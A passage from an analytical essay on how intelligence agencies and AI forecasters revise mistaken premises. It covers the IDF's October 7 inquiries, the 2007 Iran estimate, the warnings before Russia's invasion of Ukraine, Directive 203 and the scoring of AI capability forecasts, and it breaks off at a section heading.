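The army published its main inquiry in February 2025. The army judged the surprise and collapse worse than those of 1973, according to Ynet's *IDF Military Intelligence*. The causes it listed included its misunderstanding of Hamas, its failure to deal with Jericho Wall and the gap between the threat and its preparations.

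Turgeman's panel, which reviewed the quality of these inquiries, reported in November 2025. TRT World quotes its finding that army units held "high-quality and exceptional intelligence" before the attack, and that the army had not raised its readiness in response. The panel called the failure long-standing and systemic, and recommended a separate investigation of Jericho Wall.

Numa also found, preliminarily, that the army had enough information but misread it. According to his team, the belief that Hamas was deterred persisted under three chiefs of staff and several heads of Military Intelligence. Israel National News' *October 7th massacre* (2026) quotes Numa as saying in the summer of 2026 that the army had failed "to realize that we did not understand Hamas". He was shocked that some units had thought speech-to-text software could replace Arabic specialists. A transcript would have included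 the verse in V.'s exercise, but someone would still have had to recognise its source.

Numa's final report does not seem to have appeared by early December 2026. In October Oren Solomon, a reserve brigadier general who had led one of the army's inquiry teams, complained in Srugim's *הבכיר הביטחוני מטיל פצצה* that the findings, which would have criticised powerful people, were still unpublished after ten months. He named Gadi Eisenkot, now a leading politician, who was chief of staff when the first version arrived, and Eyal Zamir, the current chief of staff, who once headed Southern Command. Zamir appointed Numa and is therefore in part a subject of the investigation he ordered.

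### Overruled in 1973, outnumbered in 2023

Bar-Joseph says that in 1973 many officers saw the danger, but the head of Military Intelligence ignored them. He says that in 2023 most of the directorate was wrong along with its head, and calls this "intolerable conformity".

If he is right, the reforms after 1973 addressed a problem that was no longer the main one. A devil's advocate unit and a right to write dissenting memos help when people disagree with their superiors and cannot get heard, but much less when nearly everyone agrees. In September 2023 the unit's head reached every important reader but did not persuade them. Red teams drawn from the same organisation can also share its premise, as Israel's did.

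The contrast is less clear than it sounds. V., her commander and the head of the devil's advocate unit all dissented, and Lawfare describes soldiers watching the border who reported suspicious activity for a year. Ynet counts only two or three people in Military Intelligence, all fairly junior, who insisted that Hamas could act on the plan. But historians have had fifty years to find the dissenters of 1973, and most of the records from 2023 are still secret, so more names may emerge.

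Since the attack, the army has begun to base its readiness on what enemies can do rather than on what it thinks they intend, Srugim's *הרמטכ"ל אייל זמיר* reports. It has more than doubled the forces on standby in every sector and will update its attack scenarios every six months. A wrong premise about Hamas's intentions would then do less damage. But the policy is expensive, and an army short of soldiers may struggle to sustain it through years of quiet. According to Ynet's *Three years after Oct. 7, IDF changes as Hamas, Hezbollah endure*, Military Intelligence says it now gives more prominence to minority assessments and less weight to reassuring signs, though nobody can yet tell whether this works.

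### The case against the political leaders

Some Israelis think this account puts too much of the blame on intelligence officers. Successive governments chose to contain Hamas. They let money from Qatar into Gaza and, between 2021 and 2023, avoided striking Hamas to separate it from Islamic Jihad. In 2023 former security officials warned that the crisis over Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu's judicial reforms was weakening deterrence. Leaders whose policy depended on the premise had reason to welcome estimates that supported it, and officers may have sensed this without being told.

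Netanyahu's office said that he never received the Jericho Wall document and that nobody showed him a Hamas plan for a mass raid. He later acknowledged receiving the April 2018 paper, but quoted only its milder part and left out the sentence about Hamas's future aspirations and its intention to grow much stronger. His defenders can answer that Military Intelligence had told him an attack was unlikely, and that he never saw the detailed 2022 version.

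The two explanations are compatible. Political pressure does not explain why officers lost track of earlier versions of the plan, and poor record-keeping does not explain the policy of containment. It is unclear from the available evidence how much each contributed, because the army's inquiries did not examine the politicians' decisions, which are also outside Numa's mandate.

A state commission could examine both, because the president of the Supreme Court appoints its members and it can summon ministers as well as generals. Israel still did not have one when it voted on 27 October 2026, more than three years after the attack. Netanyahu's government first argued that an inquiry must wait until the war ended, and later that the public would not trust members chosen by the court's president. On 25 November the new parliament gave preliminary approval, by 65 votes to 50, to a bill to create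 a commission. The bill must pass three more votes to become law. Netanyahu has since said that he would accept a state inquiry as part of a unity government, under a judge agreed by both sides, according to The Times of Israel's *In U-turn, Netanyahu says he agrees to Oct. 7 state inquiry*.

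## Estimates that dropped a premise: Iran in 2007 and Ukraine in 2022

American intelligence agencies gave up a premise about Iran's nuclear programme in 2007 and one about Russia in 2021. Both times they did so because of new intelligence, before events forced them to.

### Iran's weapons programme

In May 2005 the agencies judged that Iran was determined to develop nuclear weapons. Iranian dissidents had revealed two secret nuclear sites in 2002, and international inspectors had since found a pattern of concealment. *CIA Support to Policymakers* (Treverton, 2013) describes how the agencies came to revise this view. By early June 2007 they had nearly finished a new National Intelligence Estimate, whose draft essentially repeated the 2005 judgements. But a years-long collection effort had begun to produce important new information, and the agencies delayed the estimate to evaluate it.

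Analysts assessed the new information in light of the old, then went back over their old assessments in light of the new, as premise revision requires. ODNI's *Iran* (2007), the published summary of the estimate, compares the results with those of 2005:

| Question | May 2005 | November 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Is Iran trying to build nuclear weapons? | It is determined to, though not immovable (high confidence) | It halted its weapons programme in autumn 2003 (high confidence) and had not restarted it by mid-2007 (moderate confidence) |
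| Does it still want them? | Yes, as above | It is at least keeping the option open (moderate-to-high confidence), but its present intention is unknown |
| How soon could it succeed? | A weapon is unlikely before the early to middle 2010s (moderate confidence) | It could probably make enough uranium for a weapon between 2010 and 2015 (moderate confidence) |

The timetable hardly changed. The agencies also became more confident that Iran had run a secret weapons programme before 2003. They dropped the belief that Iran was still pursuing a weapon regardless of the consequences, and inferred from the halt that its leaders weighed advantages and disadvantages. In the estimate, the agencies stated that they did not assume Iran intended to acquire nuclear weapons, and treated its intent as a question to examine. They also stated that they still assumed the goals and structure of Iran's leadership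 would stay much as they had been since 1989.

Iran had an obvious motive to fake evidence of a halt. Suppose, using invented figures, that an analyst had put the chance of a halt at 10% and thought a real halt had a 30% chance of producing such evidence. If Iran had only a 3% chance of planting equally convincing evidence while the programme continued, the analyst should raise the probability of a halt to 53%. If Iran's chance of planting it was 10%, the analyst should raise the probability only to 25%.

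The agencies therefore checked repeatedly for disinformation. Under rules adopted after the mistaken Iraq estimate of 2002, the organisations that collected the intelligence had to formally review their own sources. The analysts wrote an annex on other ways to interpret the new information, and a separate staff reviewed the draft. Michael Hayden, the director of the CIA, said he had questioned two of the estimate's leading authors over several afternoons and told them to prove their conclusion.

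Outsiders could not repeat these checks because the published summary left out the evidence, an omission Phillips (2008) complained about in *The Iran National Intelligence Estimate*. Treverton reports that later information tended to confirm the halt and that intelligence chiefs were still repeating the main findings in early 2012. This is reassuring, but it comes largely from the agencies that made the judgement.

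President George W. Bush wondered whether analysts were trying so hard to avoid repeating their failure on Iraq that they had underestimated Iran. That may have affected them, but it cannot easily explain the change, because the June draft also came after the Iraq failure and kept the old view.

### A misleading headline

The published summary opened with the judgement that Iran had halted its "nuclear weapons program". A footnote defined the program as work on weapon design and secret work on uranium, excluding Iran's declared civil enrichment. But enrichment worried other governments most, because the same technology can produce fuel for power stations or material for bombs. Iran had resumed enrichment in January 2006, and the United Nations had imposed sanctions that December.

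Treverton points out that the supply of bomb material, not the weapon's design, determined how soon Iran could have a bomb. The key judgements never said this plainly, and many readers took the halt to mean the danger had receded. Iran's president called the estimate a great victory, and Bush thought it weakened support abroad for new sanctions.

The 2007 estimate opened with the halt in Iran's nuclear weapons programme partly because new analytic standards, Intelligence Community Directive 203, required analysts to draw attention to changed judgements. The heads of the agencies also expected the text to stay secret and to reach only officials who knew the subject. Bush released it within a week, partly because he expected it to leak. The 2005 judgement was already public, so members of Congress were bound to compare the two.

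Expecting the estimate to stay secret was optimistic, because the law that required it also asked for an unclassified summary, as the Federation of American Scientists noted. Treverton thinks the summary should have begun with a prominent warning that it was not about the civil programme. The analysts had explained what had changed, but readers also needed to be told there what had stayed the same.

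Other critics questioned the estimate's view that the halt resulted from international pressure after Iran's secret work was exposed. Henry Kissinger, a former secretary of state, suggested that the American invasion of Iraq might instead have frightened Iran's leaders. The reason matters to the forecast because that fear could fade once American troops were tied down in Iraq. Critics also asked how long the agencies would need to notice a restart, given that they had taken about four years to detect the halt. The published judgements listed no events that would reveal a restart.

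### Why some governments expected the invasion of Ukraine

Russia massed troops near Ukraine in the spring of 2021, partly withdrew them, and began a larger build-up in the autumn. *Blinded by Bias* (Sweijs, van Aken and colleagues, 2025) draws on 44 interviews with senior officials from five countries and NATO headquarters. It found that the American government at first took the build-up for an attempt to extract limited concessions, but dropped that view when intelligence clearly pointed to plans for an invasion.

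By October 2021 American officials were warning the White House that a major attack was likely. Former officials told The Intercept (2022) that the evidence probably came partly from intercepted messages among Russian officials and officers, not from President Vladimir Putin's own communications. Many people must receive orders before a large invasion, so the plan became harder to hide as preparations advanced.

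British officials noticed that important units sent to Belarus for an exercise in September had stayed there, along with large stocks of ammunition. Later, American officials saw blood supplies moving towards the border. These were a better indicator of an invasion than more tanks would have been, because an army can use tanks just to frighten a neighbour but has much less use for blood supplies if it does not expect casualties.

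American officials assessed Russia's plan to invade separately from Putin's decision to carry it out. In December 2021 they still said that he had not made up his mind, and President Joe Biden said he was convinced only in the last week before the invasion of 24 February 2022. Officials had expected attacks on 20 January and 16 February that did not come. Those misses were evidence about the timing but provided little evidence about whether Russia would invade.

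French military intelligence also followed the build-up closely, but it thought that conquering Ukraine would have a "monstrous cost" and that Russia had other options. It was not persuaded that Russia would invade until the evening before the attack. German officials mostly saw the troops as a bargaining tool, and the head of Germany's foreign intelligence service was in Ukraine when the invasion began.

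President Volodymyr Zelensky of Ukraine later said he had taken the build-up for a threat. Three days before the attack, his defence minister said it was not imminent, according to War on the Rocks. Ukraine's leaders also wanted to avoid panic and economic damage, so their public statements are an imperfect guide to what they believed. But some NATO governments took those statements as a reason to doubt the warnings.

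### High costs and a government willing to bear them

Many outside experts also thought that the costs ruled out a full invasion. Driedger and Polianskii (2023), in *Utility-based predictions of military escalation*, surveyed these forecasts and found that the experts had correctly expected an invasion to be extremely costly and Russia's leaders to have plenty of information suggesting so. But the experts had wrongly expected those leaders to judge the costs accurately and to be unwilling to risk them.

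In their 1962 estimate on Cuba, American analysts had similarly inferred from the dangers of a step that Moscow would not take it. Driedger and Polianskii, who had thought a full invasion unlikely, found that Russia had accepted growing risks in its military operations since the mid-2000s. But they say that before 2022 there was little evidence of this, and Russia's earlier attacks could still be seen as bold but calculated.

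Sweijs and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement among governments to psychological biases. One is mirror imaging, in which officials assume that a foreign leader weighs costs as they would. French, German and Dutch officials found it hard to imagine that Putin would put territory ahead of prosperity. Some European officials also distrusted American and British intelligence because it had been wrong about Iraq's weapons.

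These two doubts reinforce each other. Suppose one official puts the chance of invasion at 30% and another at 5%. If both give the American intelligence a likelihood ratio of 10, the first official's estimate rises to 81% and the second's to 34%. If the second official also distrusts the Americans and lowers the ratio to 3, his or her estimate rises only to 14%.

Neither official has necessarily made a logical error, and the sceptics had been right in the spring of 2021. Sweijs and colleagues acknowledge the risk of hindsight bias in their study and note that Putin could have called off the attack.

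### The premise that Russia would win quickly

The agencies that foresaw Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine were wrong about what would follow. American officials thought Kyiv could fall within days, and reportedly offered to evacuate Zelensky. Ukraine held the capital, and Russian forces withdrew from the area within weeks. Scott Berrier, then head of the US Defense Intelligence Agency, later admitted that he had wrongly doubted Ukraine's will to fight.

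Good intelligence about Russia's plan could not correct this premise, because Russian commanders held it too. They had prepared supplies for only a few days of fighting, and some soldiers had packed dress uniforms for a victory parade. An intercepted plan can show what an army intends and expects, but not whether those expectations are realistic. To judge that, analysts had to assess Russian training and command and Ukrainian morale, which is harder than counting tanks. American intelligence agencies also knew less about Ukraine than about Russia.

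The premise may even have helped the Americans forecast the invasion, since an attack looks more plausible if the attacker can expect a quick victory. The French judged more accurately how hard conquest would be, but wrongly concluded that Russia would not invade. A correct forecast is therefore weak evidence that all the beliefs behind it are correct.

One official told Sweijs and colleagues that predictions of Kyiv's fall within 72 hours slowed NATO's response, because nobody thought Ukraine had a chance. Some analysts later blamed their errors on unpredictable events, such as Putin ignoring military advice, according to The National Interest's *Why Did the Experts Fail to Predict Russia's Invasion of Ukraine?*. Tetlock had heard the same outside-shock defence from experts whose forecasts failed.

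### What the two revisions have in common

In both cases the agencies obtained new and fairly direct evidence of what the other government was doing, and analysts already had an alternative hypothesis that could explain it. The 2005 estimate had described Iran as "not immovable", and Iran had publicly agreed to suspend enrichment in 2003. Russia had already attacked Ukraine in 2014, and British military planners considered the possibility of a large-scale war from early in the crisis.

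The agencies also told readers that their view had changed. The Iran summary included a comparison with the 2005 estimate. Over Ukraine, the American and British governments briefed their allies and published some of their intelligence. RUSI's *Ukraine and Intelligence Prebuttal* describes the risks of publishing intelligence, which include exposing sources and losing credibility through repeated warnings.

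These similarities do not show why the agencies changed their minds. The agencies told readers about the revisions only after making them, so telling readers cannot have caused them. New evidence and a ready alternative are not enough to cause a revision either. Israeli intelligence had Hamas's written plan and a warrant officer who explained what it meant, but kept its premise. France received American intelligence and counted an invasion among the possibilities, but also kept its premise.

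The agencies also appear to have been right to drop the premise in both cases. A fair test would need cases in which dropping a premise was a mistake, and enough cases to separate the effect of better evidence from the effect of greater trust in its source.

### Directive 203 in practice

ODNI first issued Directive 203 on 21 June 2007, a few weeks after the Iran draft that repeated the old view. The current version, from 2015, requires analysts to state their key assumptions and, where appropriate, name indicators that would alter their judgements. They must also say whether a major judgement differs from earlier published analysis and, if it does, explain what new information or reasoning led to the change.

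An analyst of the island dispute could meet these requirements in a short paragraph. The analyst would state that the estimate assumes a cautious government, and that a landing would be much more likely if that assumption were wrong. The analyst would name the requisitioning of car ferries as a reason to reconsider, and would report that the chance of a landing had risen from 10% to 31% because a dockworker had seen the ships loading live ammunition.

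Amendments since 2015 have required yearly training and made the official who hears analysts' complaints more independent, but have left these rules in place. ODNI does not appear to have revised them in 2025 or 2026.

Evidence of compliance is patchy. The Pentagon inspector general's *Evaluation of Controls over the Application of Analytic Standards* (2023) examined the Army, Navy and Marine Corps intelligence centres and US Cyber Command. All four had programmes to apply the standards, but newly arrived analysts were not trained in them during the pandemic. The three centres reviewed fewer finished reports against the standards, and Cyber Command, which was not formally required to do these reviews, stopped them in March 2020. The inspectors looked at training and procedures, so their findings cannot show whether analysts who follow the directive revise false premises sooner.

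The directive also forbids analysts to shape a judgement to suit a policy. In 2025 an American intelligence assessment contradicted the Trump administration's claim of a direct link between Venezuela's government and violent crime in the United States. Just Security reports that the chief of staff to the director of national intelligence told analysts to revise the assessment so that nobody could use it against the director or the president. They softened the language but kept the judgement. If they had reversed it, the directive would have required them to explain what new information or reasoning had changed it, and an order from a superior would not have qualified.

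## How forecasters responded when AI beat their forecasts

AI forecasters don't have to follow anything like Directive 203, but since 2021 some have published forecasts precise enough to score, and a few have written down why they later changed their minds.

### Steinhardt's contests, 2021–2023

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, set up a contest to predict AI systems' scores on four benchmarks, or standard sets of test problems. The forecasters were professionals on Hypermind, a platform that pays for accurate probabilities. One benchmark, MATH, consists of problems from mathematics competitions. The best system could then solve 6.9% of them, and the forecasters expected 12.7% by 30 June 2022. The actual figure was 50.3% (Steinhardt 2022, *AI forecasting one year in*). The forecasters had not expected a score that high until 2025, and even that forecast had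 struck Steinhardt as surprisingly high.

They also underestimated progress on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams from high school to postgraduate level, where they expected 57% and the best system reached 68%. Both results were far in the tails of the forecasters' distributions. Progress was somewhat faster than they expected on a video benchmark, but somewhat slower on one that uses images altered to fool AI systems.

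The forecasters had some excuses. Google published the MATH result on the day the question closed, so a day's delay would have made the forecast look much better. Hypermind's software also limited how wide a distribution people could enter. Steinhardt could check the second excuse because he had paid about $2,500 for a separate forecast from Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record. Samotsvety used software without that limit, and the 50.3% result was already around the 75th percentile of its forecast for the 2026 MATH score.

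Steinhardt then registered his own forecasts for June 2023 and gave his reasons. The best MATH score was 69.6%, near the middle of his distribution, and the MMLU result was also fairly close to the middle. Hypermind's forecasters, who had a month's more information, predicted the MATH result well, but the MMLU result again fell far outside their range.

Steinhardt (2023), in *AI forecasting two years in*, also checked his reasons against what had happened. He had identified most of the sources of improvement on MATH but had forgotten that larger models usually train on more data. A forecaster who checks only the number can easily miss such a mistake when the number is about right.

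### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, 169 superforecasters and subject experts took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. They made forecasts about AI, pandemics, nuclear war and other dangers, tried to persuade one another, and could then revise their forecasts.

The superforecasters' early forecasts for MATH in 2024 had a 95th percentile of 55%, barely above the score that Google announced as the tournament began. They raised these forecasts in the final stage. One participant cited Steinhardt's contest as "a warning to not underestimate future progress".

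The revised forecasts were still too low. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored the questions that had closed by mid-2025. On three AI benchmarks, the participants had given these probabilities to what happened:

| Benchmark | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
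| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |

If we treat the two groups' views as rival hypotheses, these results favour the experts over the superforecasters by likelihood ratios of about 2.3, 3.5 and 2.2. If the results were independent, the combined ratio would be about 17. But the same few language models drove progress on all three benchmarks, so the evidence is closer to a single result with a ratio of 2 or 3. Across all 38 questions the institute scored, the two groups were about equally accurate. The benchmark results are a reason to trust superforecasters somewhat less about AI, but not about other subjects.

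### The survey of forecasts for 2025

Forecasters came closer when AI Digest, a website about AI progress, asked them in a survey what would happen by the end of 2025. Epoch AI, a research organisation, analysed the answers with the survey's organisers. The 421 participants came mainly through the site's newsletter and its posts on X. Most had some experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

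| Question | At the time of the survey | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; 1 is a human expert baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (professional hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard maths problems) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
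| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

Most of these people had chosen to take part because they followed AI closely, and they already expected fast progress. Their accuracy therefore does not show that the forecasters of 2022 had learned from their mistakes.

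On Cybench, some participants did not extrapolate the existing trend. Others thought companies would avoid reporting high hacking scores because these would attract scrutiny. Forecasters who made this assumption about what companies publish could correct it without changing their beliefs about how fast AI was improving.

The revenue error is harder to blame on a side assumption. The survey's starting figure was out of date, and the correct one was about $6.4 billion. But many participants expected revenue to double or triple in a year, and it grew about 4.8 times. Even tripling the correct figure would have given only $19.2 billion. Participants could also give a range they were 80% sure contained the answer, and only 58% of the revenue ranges did.

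While the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3, a model that raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to about 25%. The median forecast was about 30% below the eventual result before the announcement and about 10% above it afterwards. Forecasters therefore overreacted slightly to o3, but their forecasts became more accurate.

Participants who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted benchmark scores about as accurately as those who expected it later. The two groups may disagree less about benchmark scores than about what the scores mean. Epoch AI gives the example of forecasters Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil, who disagree greatly about when human-level AI will arrive, largely because Erdil thinks benchmarks are a poor guide to it.

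They disagree about the premise that benchmark gains carry over to real work. A high benchmark score is about equally likely whether or not the premise is true, so it is weak evidence either way. Revenue is better evidence, since customers mostly pay for work they find useful. Revenue has grown faster than expected, which supports the premise, although some companies may buy AI tools hoping they will become useful later.

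### A panel that answered the same question twice

The Forecasting Research Institute has also run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel since the summer of 2025, a monthly survey of AI scientists, people in industry, economists, policy researchers, superforecasters and members of the public.

Several of the panel's early forecasts soon looked too cautious. In late 2025 the median expert expected AI to solve 33% of the problems on a hard programming benchmark by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached that score soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that the score meant five problems out of 15, and that four earlier models had already solved three between them.

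In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the panel's first report, the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics by 2040. AI solved one in the autumn of 2026. Spread evenly over the period, the median forecast would have implied a chance of about 6% in the first year. The experts were right that AI would probably succeed, but it did so much sooner than most of them can have expected.

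A third forecast used figures from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR measures an AI model's time horizon. This is the length of task the model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. In April 2026 the longest time horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for a new Anthropic model.

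The same survey repeated a question from nine months earlier about how important AI would be to society by 2040. On the answer scale, level 7 is a technology of the decade, like credit cards, level 8 is a technology of the century, like electricity, and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, like agriculture. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers of the 264 experts and superforecasters who took part both times. The experts' mean rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Of the 264 participants, 74% stayed within one level of their first answer, 15% went up by more than one level and 11% went down by more than one level.

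It is tempting to call this stubborn, since AI had advanced so quickly in those nine months. But whether a rise of 0.2 is too small depends on what each panellist thought the news would mean. Suppose a panellist expects level 8.5 if benchmark gains carry over to ordinary work and level 7.5 if they do not, and thinks it 40% likely that they do. The panellist's average is then 7.9. Nine months of rapid benchmark gains follow, and the right new average depends on how much more likely such gains were if the premise is true:

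| Likelihood ratio of the gains | New probability that gains carry over | New average level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 7.90 |
| 2 | 57% | 8.07 |
| 10 | 87% | 8.37 |

A rise of about 0.2 would be an overreaction in the first case, roughly right in the second and much too small in the third. Nobody asked the panellists beforehand which case they were in, so their small average movement isn't evidence of either stubbornness or good judgement. Tetlock avoided this problem with his country experts by having them commit to the likelihoods first. The panel could do the same by asking members how they would answer the question about 2040 if, say, the time horizon passed eight hours within a year.

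Some large revisions also don't show up in the summary figures. A panellist who moved from "technology of the century" to "technology of the millennium" would still count as moving no more than one level. The share of experts who thought "technology of the century" the most likely outcome rose from 38% to 53%. Among superforecasters, it replaced "technology of the decade" as the most common choice.

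The panel gave its second answers in the spring of 2026, before that year's most striking results in mathematics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* and *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* describe the panel's next two surveys, which covered other subjects.

### Forecasters who named their reasons

Some forecasters have said which belief they gave up. In 2025 Robert de Neufville wrote that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. He thought they might be the wrong tool because they seemed poor at producing new insights near the frontier of human knowledge. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he dropped that premise because AI was solving important open problems in mathematics. He also noted that AI systems held five of the top ten places in a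 forecasting competition that humans also entered. The competition is the better evidence, since a system could prove theorems and still be bad at forecasting elections. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company, so he has an interest in the new view, but anyone can check the competition's results.

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, named five tasks that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year, and five harder ones that she put at about 20%. By mid-August, in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), she judged that AI was reaching milestones 30–50% faster than she had predicted, with the biggest surprises in mathematics. AI had arguably managed one of the five harder tasks, writing a publishable mathematics paper, but she thought it was still far from organising a wedding. Forecasts of 20% imply one success in five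 over the whole year, and more than four months remained.

Cotra had also estimated the probability of an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up AI research and so improves ever faster. She did not think the early milestones meant she should raise that probability proportionally. She had chosen the tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and such tasks are also easier for AI. That is a good reason to give them less weight, but it was just as good a reason in January. Forecasters are more convincing when they state such reasons before the results arrive.

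The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made a much larger revision. Early in 2026, he would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published on 13 November 2026, he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

Mathematics was a large part of Patel's reason. AI struggled with school competitions in 2024 but solved a Millennium Prize problem in 2026, mostly by searching persistently and connecting known ideas. Critics reply that AI still rarely asks deep new questions. Patel answers that it solved the problem anyway, and that AI companies mainly need training methods that work, which they can test, rather than new theory.

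Patel seems to have dropped his premise that models' weak ability to learn would stop AI from rapidly improving AI. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he still holds that this weakness limits models in ordinary jobs, and he thinks the claim that current systems could automate all office work is "totally wrong".

Patel had been wrong before about what AI progress in mathematics would imply. In 2023 he asked the mathematics educator Grant Sanderson whether an AI that could win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad would be able to do anything a human can. Sanderson expected it to be just another benchmark. AI reached the gold standard in 2025, and in a later interview, *Grant Sanderson*, Patel agrees that Sanderson was right. Patel's new argument is narrower because he generalizes from mathematics only to AI research, not to all human work. But it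 still assumes that AI research is as easy to check as a proof.

### The AI Futures Project

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research, in April 2025. The group then moved its own forecasts later, and in 2026 it moved them earlier again:

| Update | Change in the forecast | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace a company's software engineers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030 | Time horizons were doubling faster than they had assumed, and Kokotajlo lowered the time horizon he thought such an AI would need |
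| August 2026 | Slightly earlier | New methods based on revenue and on how much AI speeds up programmers |
| November 2026 | All the authors expected AI that could replace human AI researchers in 2027, when even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given only a 50% chance of it before 2029 | A METR report on Anthropic |

In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) used new measurements to shorten the estimated doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 or 4.5. Kokotajlo also cut the required time horizon at 80% success from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. This second change was a judgement about a side assumption, since no measurement could establish the right requirement.

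In August the group went further and stopped relying on time horizons as its main yardstick. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explained in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knew what time horizon would be enough, or whether any would. The group had changed a premise, but its forecast barely moved, so someone who looked only at the dates would have missed the change.

The November report came from METR researchers who had spent three months studying Anthropic from the inside. They estimated that the company's AI was improving about twice as fast as in the past (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times as fast) and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. From these figures, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their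 model had given less than a 4% chance of such a speedup by November.

By Box's check, a result that improbable is a reason to doubt the model. Lifland and colleagues considered several explanations for the error but could not settle on one. For one of their new forecasts, they kept the old model and discarded every simulated future that did not match METR's estimate, which gave a median of February 2027 for AI that could replace human researchers. This method works only if the few remaining simulations are a good guide to what comes next, which is doubtful if the model contains a mistake. The group also used simpler extrapolations, which mostly gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028, so its conclusion does not depend on the old model alone.

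### Whether the November report was news

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought that people surprised by METR's report had made their mistake earlier. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, he points out that Anthropic had published an estimate of at least a 1.5-fold speed-up six weeks before the report. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he describes many of the revisions as people "fixing their failure to update previously", but he also worries that some had now gone too far.

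He may be right about some of them, but a late revision can also be reasonable. An AI company benefits from appearing to advance quickly, so outsiders had reason to discount its own figures. For those who did, METR's agreement was new evidence, just as a second agent's report is for an analyst who doubts the first.

METR was not a fully independent source, though. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* notes that METR used Anthropic's own measure of capability and data that nobody else can see. METR's researchers could check the company's reasoning, but any error in the underlying figures would probably have carried over into their conclusions. Whether the acceleration was real or partly an effect of measurement is a separate question from whether forecasters reacted sensibly to the report.

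### Do benchmark gains carry over to real work?

The writer Ramez Naam kept the premise that gains on benchmarks carry over poorly to real work. In September 2026 he argued that an intelligence explosion was not close, partly because there was no sign yet that AI progress was speeding up. METR's report undercut that argument, but he had others. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that AI handles much shorter tasks in messy real work than benchmark trends predict, and that the gap is growing. Such data could change his mind in a way that another high benchmark score could not, because the gap would shrink if he were wrong.

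METR has begun to test less tidy work itself. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report continued fast progress, but weaker results on tasks that need judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing good evaluations is part of AI research, so the models' failure to do it counts somewhat against Patel's comparison with mathematics, though less than it would if companies couldn't make progress by testing many mediocre ideas.

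Ege Erdil, now a researcher at Google DeepMind, accepts that AI is improving quickly but doubts another premise of the intelligence explosion Kokotajlo expects, that AI could keep making itself much better with a roughly fixed supply of computing power and real-world data. He thinks there is too little evidence that this loop would run for long. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a discussion published on 27 November, Erdil put the chance of an explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029 at around 20%, and Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. He had earlier argued for timelines of several decades, so he too may have shortened his timeline, unless he is now forecasting a different milestone.

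The gap between Erdil's 20% and Kokotajlo's 50% is small compared with how much people argue about it. If no explosion came before 2029, an observer who had trusted the two men equally should raise their confidence in Erdil's view only from 50% to about 62%. If one did come, their confidence in Kokotajlo's view should rise to about 71%. The two men's forecasts for 2027 will provide an earlier test. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence that year, while Erdil expects AI that can beat any game on Steam, a large online games shop, and robots that fold laundry at about human speed.

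## Telling a jump in AI capability from an error of measurement

Anyone who checks the 2027 forecasts will rely partly on test scores, which can jump even when the AI has barely improved. Treating a surprising score as progress assumes that the test still measures what it did before. A forecaster who never examines that assumption may abandon a sound premise about the pace of AI because of a fault in one test.

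### Sources of a false jump

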